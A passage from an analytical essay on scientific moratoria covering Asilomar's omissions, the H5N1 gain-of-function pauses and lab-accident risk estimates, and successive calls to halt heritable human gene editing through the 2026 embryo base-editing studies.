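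Leaving out the public is harder to justify. On the third day participants received an open letter in which Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, said that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The participants never formally discussed it. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's explanation that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". When the debate came anyway, the Cambridge board heard the evidence and let the work continue, and the NIH took public comments without losing control of its guidelines. Both had a set of rules to consider by then, so a public debate in 1974 might not have gone as smoothly. But lay people proved able to judge containment, a question narrow enough for the scientists to have put on their own agenda.

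Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks the exclusion did lasting damage because scientists who govern themselves this way may win public acquiescence and keep their autonomy for a time, but eventually create distrust. Fredrickson, who was more sympathetic to the scientists, also described half a decade of recriminations after the conference. It is hard to say how much of that Asilomar caused. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that newspapers and magazines were already full of worries about human genetic engineering in the early 1970s, and Americans had other reasons to distrust experts during the Vietnam War.

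Money was another omission. Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025) describes what he calls the dark side of the meeting, and the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) recounts part of the story. Before the conference, an organiser at Stanford, who had not invented the technique, learned of a patent application on it. He said nothing, because the news would have made the meeting look like a way to lift the moratorium for profit. The patent eventually earned about $250 million. There is no sign that it changed the containment rules, which most of the people who had to follow them found annoyingly strict. But participants deciding when work could resume had a right to know who would gain from it.

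Berg came to doubt that the model would work again. In remarks that Asimov reprints, he said that Asilomar had succeeded because scientists acted before a fixed opposition formed, whereas later technologies involved economic self-interest and ethical conflict from the start. The patent suggests that the contrast was less sharp than he remembered. His point about timing is stronger, as is a related point about the number of people involved. In 1974 a single letter could reach nearly everyone able to do the experiments, and a handful of funders could enforce it. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* notes that the original meeting included nobody from China or the Global South. The organisers of the 2025 anniversary meeting, where mirror life was among the subjects, had to invite people from both.

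## Enhanced pathogens, 2004–2017: a voluntary halt and a funding pause

The Asilomar rules dealt with accidents. American officials began to worry much more about deliberate misuse in late 2001, when somebody posted anthrax spores to politicians and news organisations. A committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink then wrote the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually known as the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", meaning experiments that would:

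- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change the range of species that a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen to escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone to turn a pathogen or toxin into a weapon

The committee did not propose suspending any of this. It wanted the biosafety committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA work at about 400 American institutions to approve such experiments in advance, and it left journals to screen papers. It doubted that regulating only American researchers would achieve much, since the tools and information were already widespread.

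The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* calls the report the most influential document on biosecurity since 2001, and the government followed the report's advice to set up a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. But the list only helped reviewers spot a worrying experiment and gave them no criterion for refusing one. The government had no formal review process for such research until 2012. By then, two laboratories had done experiments that plainly belonged on the list.

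### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that occasionally infects people, usually those who handle poultry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security* reports about 600 human cases between 2003 and early 2013, with death rates of up to 60% among laboratory-confirmed cases. The virus very rarely spreads from person to person. Virologists disagreed about whether it could evolve to spread easily between people, and therefore about how much governments should spend on preparing for it.

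In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had made a form of H5N1 that spread between ferrets through the air. Researchers use ferrets because influenza viruses that spread easily among them often spread easily among people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. The NIH had supported both projects.

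The two groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the new advisory board had to advise whether the journals should publish them. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, told The New Atlantis for *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* that the members at first agreed unanimously that the world should know H5N1 could become transmissible, but that the journals should leave out the exact mutations. The board later recommended publishing both papers with some revisions because of their value to science and public health, though Relman dissented. Both papers appeared in full in the spring of 2012.

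One problem was that the board had to rely on the researchers' own descriptions of what they had made. Fouchier had called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He later said that it spread less readily than seasonal influenza and did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Michael Imperiale, another board member, told *Science* that neither point had come across in the paper he reviewed. It is hard to know what the board would have decided initially if it had understood this. The months of delay could protect only the details, because everyone in the field had known since the Malta conference that such a virus could be made.

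### Sixty days that became a year

On 20 January 2012, while the papers were still being disputed, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They agreed not to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), to stop experiments with existing ferret-transmissible viruses. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that the advisory board's chair, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea along with Fouchier and Kawaoka, and that they modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium.

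The signatories wanted time to explain the benefits of the research, describe their safety measures, and let governments review their policies. None of this required learning anything new about the chance of an escape or its consequences. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had settled the conditions for future work. The researchers agreed, so the pause no longer had an end date.

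By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka were impatient. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, they argued that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide, and that nobody could assess the danger from H5N1 without more experiments, for instance on how readily it adapts to mammals and whether it becomes milder as it does. Charlier modelled this difficulty, in which only the risky step produces the information. The need for more experiments is a fair point about the natural threat, but it does much less to answer worries about laboratory accidents, which researchers could have studied by examining accident records or testing containment, without making a new virus.

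The halt ended in January 2013, when Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) declared in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that the halt's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They said that work could resume only where researchers had permission from their government and institution, suitable facilities and proper oversight. Work in the United States, and American-funded work abroad, remained on hold because the US government had not yet decided on its conditions. Elsewhere, most of those who judged that the aims had been met were researchers who wanted to resume their work.

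The hardest practical question was how secure the laboratories had to be. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and few laboratories have level 4, which is for the most dangerous pathogens. Dutch advisers were satisfied with Fouchier's enhanced version of level 3, while Canada's public health agency required level 4 for the same kind of virus. *A Plea for Caution*, a February 2012 objection, had argued for confining the work to a few level 4 laboratories because the benefit depended on an unlikely event and the possible harm was enormous. The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee rejected that restriction because too few laboratories would qualify, which would slow research. It recommended extra precautions at level 3 instead. Staff would work in pairs, have access to a licensed H5N1 vaccine, and keep away from susceptible birds for five days after handling the virus.

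Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported that in February 2013 the US health department published criteria for funding H5N1 experiments. Soon afterward, twenty-two virologists announced that they wanted to do similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu that had begun killing people in China. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) pointed out that no international rules existed for deciding whether such a project should go ahead.

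### The unilateralist's curse

Without international rules, the work could proceed if any one country allowed it, although an escaped virus would not stay in that country. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why this arrangement goes wrong even when everyone involved is careful and well-meaning.

Suppose that five laboratories could each carry out a project that is in fact too dangerous. Each studies the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the project safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

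1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

The chance that at least one laboratory errs is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each laboratory's chance of error and N is the number of laboratories. If p is 10%, the chance reaches 88% with 20 laboratories. The risk grows with the number of laboratories even if none becomes more reckless, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group, which is likely to be further from the truth in a larger group.

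The calculation assumes that the laboratories make independent mistakes. If all five relied on the same faulty safety study, they would tend to be wrong together, and the figure would fall towards 10%. Virologists read the same papers and train in one another's laboratories, so the true effect is probably smaller than the formula gives. Some effect remains, because national committees that looked at the same H5N1 viruses in 2012 reached different conclusions.

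Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They might pool their evidence, lower their own estimate because it is probably the highest, or accept a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues cite the recombinant DNA moratorium as an example of a field creating a group procedure where none existed. The H5N1 halt did the same for a year. The researchers then deferred to their governments, which Bostrom and colleagues warn can move the problem up a level, so that the country most optimistic about the research is the one that permits it.

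One objection is that a rule of deference also blocks good work. Suppose a project is safe and valuable but unorthodox, so each laboratory has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The table compares this project with the dangerous one under three rules.

| Who decides | Dangerous project goes ahead | Good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may proceed | 41% | 8% |
| A majority of the five | 1% | 68% |
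| Any one of the five may veto | 0.001% | 99% |

A majority vote almost always stops the dangerous project, but it also stops the good one about two times in three. Giving everyone a veto stops good work even more often, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the same curse in reverse. They also concede that history may not favour their principle, because mavericks brought about much of what people now see as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that dissenters already face lost funding, lost promotion and sometimes prosecution, and that a general rule of deference would add another obstacle. It holds that anyone who wants to stop a project should have to show the specific harm.

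In most of science, a bad idea wastes some money and then fails. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. Armstrong thinks the chemist should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. He thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most where no later stage will catch the mistake, and he names work on enhanced influenza viruses as a clear case. When challenged, he says, the researchers fell back on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. Those methods suit ordinary research, but they were not designed for small chances of enormous harm.

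### The funding pause of October 2014

The US government stepped in after a series of accidents at its own laboratories. In 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which has some of the strictest biosafety rules in the world, sent out anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead. They also shipped an influenza sample without knowing it contained a highly pathogenic bird flu. Neither accident involved an enhanced pathogen, but both made it harder to argue that good laboratories avoid such mistakes.

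On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for certain research on influenza and on SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that cause severe respiratory disease. The pause applied to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to give these viruses "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route". It did not cover tests on naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to enhance them. Officials asked researchers who already had grants, and those with private or foreign money, to stop voluntarily.

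In November the U.S. Government (2014) clarified that the pause covered every strain of influenza, including mild ones, but not computer modelling or work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. The government had stopped affected work under its contracts, but the pause was voluntary for work under existing grants. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception in writing for research "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security".

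The NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall within these terms and wrote to their lead scientists. The pause eventually halted 21 projects, and the NIH exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Many of the MERS researchers were trying to adapt the virus to mice so that they could test treatments, which enhances it for one mammal but isn't intended to make it worse for people. The wording was probably too broad, since it covered this work as well as the ferret experiments, and the exemptions let officials correct that one project at a time.

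Some scientists soon complained about the wording. In *Gain-of-function experiments* (Duprex, Fouchier, Imperiale and colleagues, 2014), Imperiale asked what "reasonably" meant and called the criterion too subjective. He also thought the CDC accidents showed that even the best laboratories make mistakes, so he wasn't defending the status quo. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* described the pause as applying to projects intended to enhance a virus, which is narrower than the government's wording. A virologist who passes a virus through animals for some other purpose may well expect it to change, and that work would fall under the official wording but not under the summary.

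The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on such research, which officials expected to take less than a year. The advisory board would draft recommendations, and the National Academies would hold public meetings to discuss them. The process would also include an explicit assessment of risks and benefits, including a comparison with safer ways of getting the same knowledge. Unlike the voluntary halt, this pause therefore included a plan to study the hazard. But whatever the findings, any new policy would have met the condition for ending the pause, even one that permitted all such research.

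### How many deaths per laboratory-year?

Supporters of the pause wanted the risk quantified. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) roughly estimated the risk of work on a virulent influenza virus that spreads between people. They started with the four infections that American laboratories licensed to handle the most dangerous pathogens had reported at biosafety level 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year). They then estimated the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic, and used past pandemics and the death rate from H5N1 to estimate the death toll.

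| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | about 1,700 | about 1.9 million |

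The published result, after rounding, is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (The article gives the smallest pandemic as 2 million deaths. This must be an error, because its own inputs produce about 17 million, and its final figure depends on that number.) Another record, from the laboratories of the national institute for infectious diseases, showed about one infection per 100 years of full-time work. That rate gave 10,000 to over 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker per year.

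The expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year is an average that comes from a very small chance of an immense disaster. In nearly every year, nobody outside the laboratory would be harmed. Lipsitch and Inglesby offered these numbers as an illustration, open to challenge. The figures might be too high because many of these laboratories exceed the ordinary level 3 standard, or because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. They might be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels and some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

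Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the same American accident record and concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. He noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus, so he started from a rate of fewer than one infection in 70,000 person-years. He then lowered that rate for each of the precautions at the Rotterdam facility, to which ten people had access. The table shows how far each of his choices lowers the estimate compared with Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

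| Input | Fouchier's assumption | Lowers the estimate by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Accident record | No virus infections in 70,000 person-years | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | At least ten times safer than ordinary level 3 | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | Prevents 65% of infections | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | Prevent 80% of infections | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 1% of the usual amount | 100 |
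| Quarantine after an exposure | One contact at most, where an adult normally has about 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | Half as transmissible in people | 2 |
| All together | | about 40 million |

The first four rows reduce the chance of an infection to about one in a million per laboratory per year. The other three reduce the chance of that infection spreading, from 5–60% to 2.5–30 in a million. Multiplying one in a million by 30 in a million gives a yearly chance of three in 100 billion that an infection occurs and spreads, or once in 33 billion years. At that rate, even a pandemic that killed 1.6 billion people would add only 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory per year.

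In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every row. The absence of virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years proves little. By the statistical bound that applied to recombinant DNA, it is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% they had used. Virus infections had also occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in Britain, Russia, China, Singapore and Taiwan. They said the tenfold allowance for better facilities and the hundredfold allowance for quarantine had no supporting data. Published studies of drugs and vaccines suggested that treated staff would be five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Many workers in the original record had already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier partly counted those benefits twice.

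Their most damaging criticism is that the factors can be multiplied together only if each precaution works regardless of whether the others have failed. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, and in most laboratory infections nobody identifies the cause. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine cannot reduce the average risk of spread by more than a factor of ten, however strict it is. In the CDC accidents, the material left the high-containment laboratory because staff thought it was harmless. The recipients therefore had no reason to take special precautions, so a single mistake bypassed all the precautions at once.

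A figure like once in 33 billion years is not believable, because the chance that at least one assumption behind it is badly wrong is far greater than that. Fouchier was still right that his laboratory was safer than the average one in the record, and the upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range takes the worst value at every step. Suppose we accept his tenfold improvement in facilities and an eightfold reduction in infectiousness, the largest his critics accepted. Suppose also that only a quarter of such viruses would be dangerous to people, an illustrative figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby. The estimate then falls by a factor of 320, to between 5 and 6,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The lower figure might be tolerable for research with large benefits, but it is difficult to think of a benefit from one laboratory that would justify the higher one.

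Fouchier responded to such calculations by arguing that nature is the greater danger. Influenza pandemics have arisen about every 30 years, and he knew of no confirmed release of influenza from a laboratory in a century of research. The possible exception is the 1977 epidemic, which some people blame on a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but he argued that nobody knows what happened and that containment was poor at the time anyway. The comparison with nature would help his case if the experiments made natural pandemics less deadly. If a natural pandemic killed 17 million people every 30 years, the average toll would be about 560,000 a year. A laboratory with an expected toll of 1,700 would have to reduce that by 0.3% to offset its own risk, and the reduction would have to be one that no safer research could have delivered.

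Fouchier maintained that only experiments like his could prove which genetic changes cause a virus to spread. The CDC had already sent teams to Cambodia because viruses there carried changes that the ferret studies had identified. His critics answered that nobody knew whether those viruses were more dangerous than others, since no one had ever picked out a pandemic strain in advance. The 2009 pandemic virus lacked a change that experts regarded as a warning sign, so surveillance based on that change might have focused on the wrong viruses. The critics also pointed out that his argument for the work's safety weakened his argument for its usefulness. The less a ferret virus resembles one that could spread among people, the safer it is to make, but the less anyone can learn from it about human pandemics.

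In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code in arguing for safer alternatives. The code, drawn up after the Nazi doctors' trial to govern experiments on people, permits risk to life only for benefits that safer methods cannot provide. The money for these experiments could instead pay for research on universal vaccines, faster vaccine production, or parts of viruses that cannot cause an infection. If that research yields most of the benefit, only the remaining benefit can justify the added risk of the dangerous experiments. This argument is stronger than one based on estimated deaths because it requires much less agreement about the numbers.

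### The review and the rules that ended the pause

The government commissioned its risk-benefit study from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the annual chance that this research would accidentally cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States, while Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for a single laboratory. Even Gryphon's lowest figure was more than 6,000 times the combined risk from a hundred laboratories as safe as Fouchier believed his own to be.

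Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* therefore doubles the figure, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that three-quarters of the research takes place elsewhere. This gives a worldwide pandemic risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or one pandemic every 125 to 6,250 years. The doubling for misuse is the weakest step, because accidents leave a record, whereas *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, notes that the behaviour of malicious people may be impossible to estimate with any confidence.

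The study's range was too wide to show where to draw a line, and the advisory board set no numerical limit in its recommendations of May 2016. The board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. This was work reasonably expected to produce a pathogen that was both likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to be highly virulent in them. A funder could still support such a project if reviewers were satisfied that the benefits justified the risks, that no safer method would do as well, that the laboratory could manage the dangers, and that the work was ethically justifiable.

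The health department adopted a framework along these lines on 19 December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. The process had taken more than three years, though it was meant to take less than one. Under the framework, the agency that wanted to fund a project first decided whether the project met the definition. If it did, the agency sent it to a panel of experts in the department, who advised on whether to fund it and with what safeguards. The framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development. It applied only to research funded by the health department, not to privately funded work.

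The new definition was much narrower than the old one. The 2014 definition covered any project that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful or more contagious in some mammal. The 2017 framework covered pathogens of any kind, but only if the result was likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent in people. A researcher could strengthen a virus considerably without meeting both conditions. The framework kept the vague term "reasonably anticipated", which Imperiale had objected to.

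By early 2023 the department had reviewed three projects under the framework, including influenza work at Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, which it approved. The pause had stopped 21. The board had intended some of that drop, because it thought the 2014 wording had covered harmless work, and some researchers had probably moved on to other subjects during the three years. But the panel could review only the projects that the funding agencies referred to it, so an outsider could not tell from the number whether dangerous proposals were rare or officials were failing to recognise them. As The New Atlantis points out, the virologists, their critics and the agencies had argued mostly among themselves. Few others took an interest until the Covid pandemic, after which the government took a much harder line.

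## Heritable gene editing, gene drives and solar geoengineering: allowing research but not use

An enhanced virus is dangerous from the moment a laboratory makes it, so a moratorium on that research has to stop the experiment. But if researchers edit a human embryo in a dish and destroy it a week later, nobody is born with the change or inherits it. Scientists and governments have therefore mostly let laboratory work on embryo editing continue and barred pregnancies with edited embryos. This avoids the problem in Charlier's model, where a pause stops the research that could justify ending the pause. However, it works only if an identifiable step separates the experiment from the irreversible harm, and gene drives and solar geoengineering may not have such a step.

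### The 2015 summit

Gene editing tools change DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. In the best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, a guide molecule finds a matching stretch of DNA and an enzyme cuts it. The cell then alters the sequence as it repairs the cut. Changes to somatic cells, such as a patient's blood cells, die with the patient, but changes to an egg, a sperm or an early embryo can pass to descendants.

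In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington. Scientific American's *All Gene-Editing Research Should Proceed Cautiously, Scientists Conclude* reprints the organisers' statement. They recommended intensive laboratory research, including work on human embryos, as long as nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy. They said clinical use would be irresponsible until "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved" and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. It would also need regulatory oversight. The organisers set no end date but asked for regular reviews.

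Laboratories can make progress on the first condition. The second is much harder to check, because the organisers did not specify whose agreement would count or who would measure it. They acknowledged each country's authority over its own territory but warned that edited genes would not stay within one country, so they could have meant a national or a global consensus. The condition is so vague that opponents could always deny it had been met, and an impatient researcher could claim it had.

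### He Jiankui and the call for a moratorium

The organisers of the second summit, held in Hong Kong in November 2018, had invited He Jiankui, a researcher from Shenzhen, to speak. In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, David Baltimore and Lovell-Badge recall learning on arrival that He had edited embryos that became twin girls, born a month earlier. He had targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar conference 43 years before and now chaired the summit, called the experiment irresponsible and spoke of "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, He Jiankui spent three years in prison and was fined 3 million yuan for violating medical regulations. A court also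 revealed that a third edited child had been born.

At least half a dozen scientists knew what He Jiankui was planning or had already done. *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists* (2019) reports that they kept quiet because he had asked them to. Jennifer Doudna, a codiscoverer of CRISPR-Cas9 editing, told Kearney in *A Viable Path Toward Responsible Use* that confidentiality rules had put these scientists in a complicated position. She suggested an anonymous reporting line to a body such as the World Health Organization. Without such reports, outsiders may learn of a breach only after a birth, because the work needs little more than a laboratory and a fertility clinic.

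In March 2019 Lander and colleagues, a group of 18 from seven countries, published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. Dev and Heinig explain in *Scientists Call for International Moratorium on Heritable Gene Editing in Humans* that the paper proposed a global halt to clinical use for a limited term, perhaps five years, while laboratory research and somatic treatments continued. After that, each country could decide for itself. A government that wanted to permit a particular use would first give public notice and consult other countries, perhaps for two years. It would then have to justify the use openly and show that its own society broadly supported it.

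The proposal was more precise than the 2015 statement because it suggested a date and specified that the required consensus was national. The notice period also partly addresses the unilateralist's curse. The country most optimistic about editing could still go ahead, but only after hearing why others had decided against it.

Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, strongly backed the proposal, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*. The heads of two American academies and Britain's Royal Society did not endorse a moratorium. In the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), they agreed that clinical use would be irresponsible at that time, but offered an international commission to define criteria for judging proposed trials.

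Some of this disagreement was about the word "moratorium". Baltimore said the summit organisers had consciously avoided it because people associated it with "very firm rules about what you can do and what you can't do". The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, counted four signatories of the 2015 statement who later called for a moratorium. Four others, including Baltimore and Doudna, supported a temporary prohibition but objected to calling it a moratorium.

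Other objections were stronger. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, the lawyer James Lawford Davies pointed out that British law already allowed editing in embryo research and prohibited its clinical use, so a moratorium might confuse people about where the boundary lay. Doudna told Kearney that she and her colleagues had effectively called for a moratorium in spring 2015 and that He Jiankui had ignored it, so she now wanted enforceable regulation. She was right that a voluntary promise cannot restrain someone who never made it. But Lander and colleagues wanted governments to commit themselves, so her objection applies better to statements scientists had made on their own.

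The two sides also disagreed about what to do in the meantime. The organisers of the 2018 summit thought it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that a 2017 report from the American academies had already suggested that countries might one day allow heritable editing for certain serious diseases. Lander and colleagues wanted countries to discuss whether to move towards trials at all. Detailed criteria can help regulators reject a bad trial, but experts who spend years describing an acceptable one may make it seem inevitable.

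The organisers of the third summit, in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". Baltimore and Lovell-Badge know of no further attempts since He's, but they are reluctant to credit the summit statements for that. His prison sentence probably also deterred others. Demand is limited because most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can already use IVF to choose an unaffected embryo.

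### What the 2025 call covered

In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing: the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include many biotechnology companies. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of evidence that heritable editing was safe, the small number of cases that needed it, and the absence of global ethical agreement. Participants in a later discussion, summarised in ISCT (2025), added that parents can consent on behalf of an embryo but later generations cannot consent.

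The three bodies also had an interest in the matter, since many of their members develop somatic treatments. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) warns that premature heritable editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. This interest helps explain why they were keen to keep somatic and heritable editing separate, though it does not make their safety concerns wrong.

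Most of the evidence suggests that they meant to halt clinical use and leave laboratory research alone. The Alliance's announcement describes heritable editing as too risky "for clinical use" and defines it as editing embryos, eggs or sperm and passing the changes to future generations, which does not happen if an embryo never leaves the laboratory. The news organisation STAT, which saw a draft, described the target as changes to eggs, sperm or embryos "destined for live births" (excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society). Devyn Smith and Tim Hunt, who both took part in the 2025 call, again argued against "the use" of heritable editing in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026).

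The supporting measures were less clear. The three bodies wanted to deny academic and financial incentives to researchers doing "unsanctioned" heritable editing, and to restrict their access to equipment and materials. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* reports that they also proposed preventing patents on related technologies and withdrawing funding from researchers who pursued heritable editing during the moratorium. A funder could apply such measures to someone preparing a pregnancy or, if it interpreted pursuing heritable editing more broadly, to someone refining the technique in embryos.

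The ambiguity grew in November 2025, when the three bodies restated their position. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) defines the practice as "editing of embryos, gametes, or germline cells". Read literally, this includes editing an embryo that researchers destroy after a week. The rest of the statement concerns safety across generations, commercial ventures and reproductive use, so the definition was probably drafted carelessly rather than meant to cover laboratory work.

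| Call | What it would stop | What could continue | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit organisers, 2015 | Any pregnancy with edited embryos or germline cells | Embryo research; somatic treatment | Safety, broad societal consensus and oversight; no date |
| Lander and colleagues, 2019 | Clinical use in every country | Embryo research; somatic treatment | A fixed term of perhaps five years, then national decisions after notice |
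| Three therapy bodies, 2025 | Clinical use, on the most natural reading | Somatic treatment; embryo research, though they did not state this clearly | Ten years; in November they added governance, medical need and safety over several generations |

Meeting the November conditions may also take longer than the ten years. ISCT wants long-term safety data from several generations of non-human primates before anyone goes further. Macaques take about four years to reach breeding age, so following just two generations into adulthood would take most of the decade, and the work couldn't start until the editing method was good enough to test.

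### The embryos edited in 2026

In June 2026 two research groups published work that used base editing on human embryos. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA and cuts at most one of the two DNA strands, whereas CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both. Early human embryos repair double-strand cuts badly and often lose large pieces of chromosome.

One group led from the University of Cambridge blocked a gene called NANOG and found that embryos need it to form the cells that later become the body. The researchers used donated IVF embryos, kept them for no more than six and a half days, and worked under a licence from Britain's fertility regulator. Using the edited embryos to start a pregnancy would have been illegal.

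The other experiment, at Columbia University, caused the argument. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) edited PCSK9, which affects cholesterol, and two genes for fetal haemoglobin. They chose these genes because other researchers had studied them thoroughly in somatic editing, and because the available embryos were healthy.

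In 13 embryos that received the editor as a protein, 47 of 77 cells had the intended PCSK9 change in both copies of the gene, 18 had it in one copy, and 12 had no change. The targeted chromosomes stayed intact in all 117 base-edited cells the team checked. In 23 cells from embryos treated with CRISPR-Cas9, the team found about two dozen breaks at the target sites. Eight of 25 embryos that received the protein developed far enough for the team to consider their early growth normal. None of the 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA got that far.

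The experiment also showed why a clinic could not safely use the method. The guide for the haemoglobin genes led the editor to several wrong places, and at the worst of these it had changed about 37% of the DNA sequences the team read. Seven of nine embryos were mosaics, with different edits in different cells. Mosaicism makes an embryo very hard to check before a pregnancy, because clinics normally test a few cells from the part that becomes the placenta, and these may not match the cells that become the child.

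The title of the June preprint described editing "without chromosomal alterations". In The Hastings Center's *Off Target*, critics objected that releasing the work before peer review, with heavy press coverage, could make embryo editing look safer than the evidence supported. Their concern proved largely justified when *Nature* published the study in September and Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reported that large chromosomal deletions had occurred, though much less often than with CRISPR-Cas9.

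According to ctrlalthuman (2026), in *Human Possibilities*, a newsletter, the chief executive of the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy said that the Columbia work defied the moratorium. On the most natural reading of the 2025 call, it did not, because the team started no pregnancy and followed the embryos for six or seven days. Jerabek and colleagues also called clinical use premature and noted that neither edit would meet the American academies' latest criteria, which would allow only common, naturally occurring variants. The chief executive's view fits only the loosest wording, such as the definition from November. In any case, the three bodies had no legal power over the experiment.

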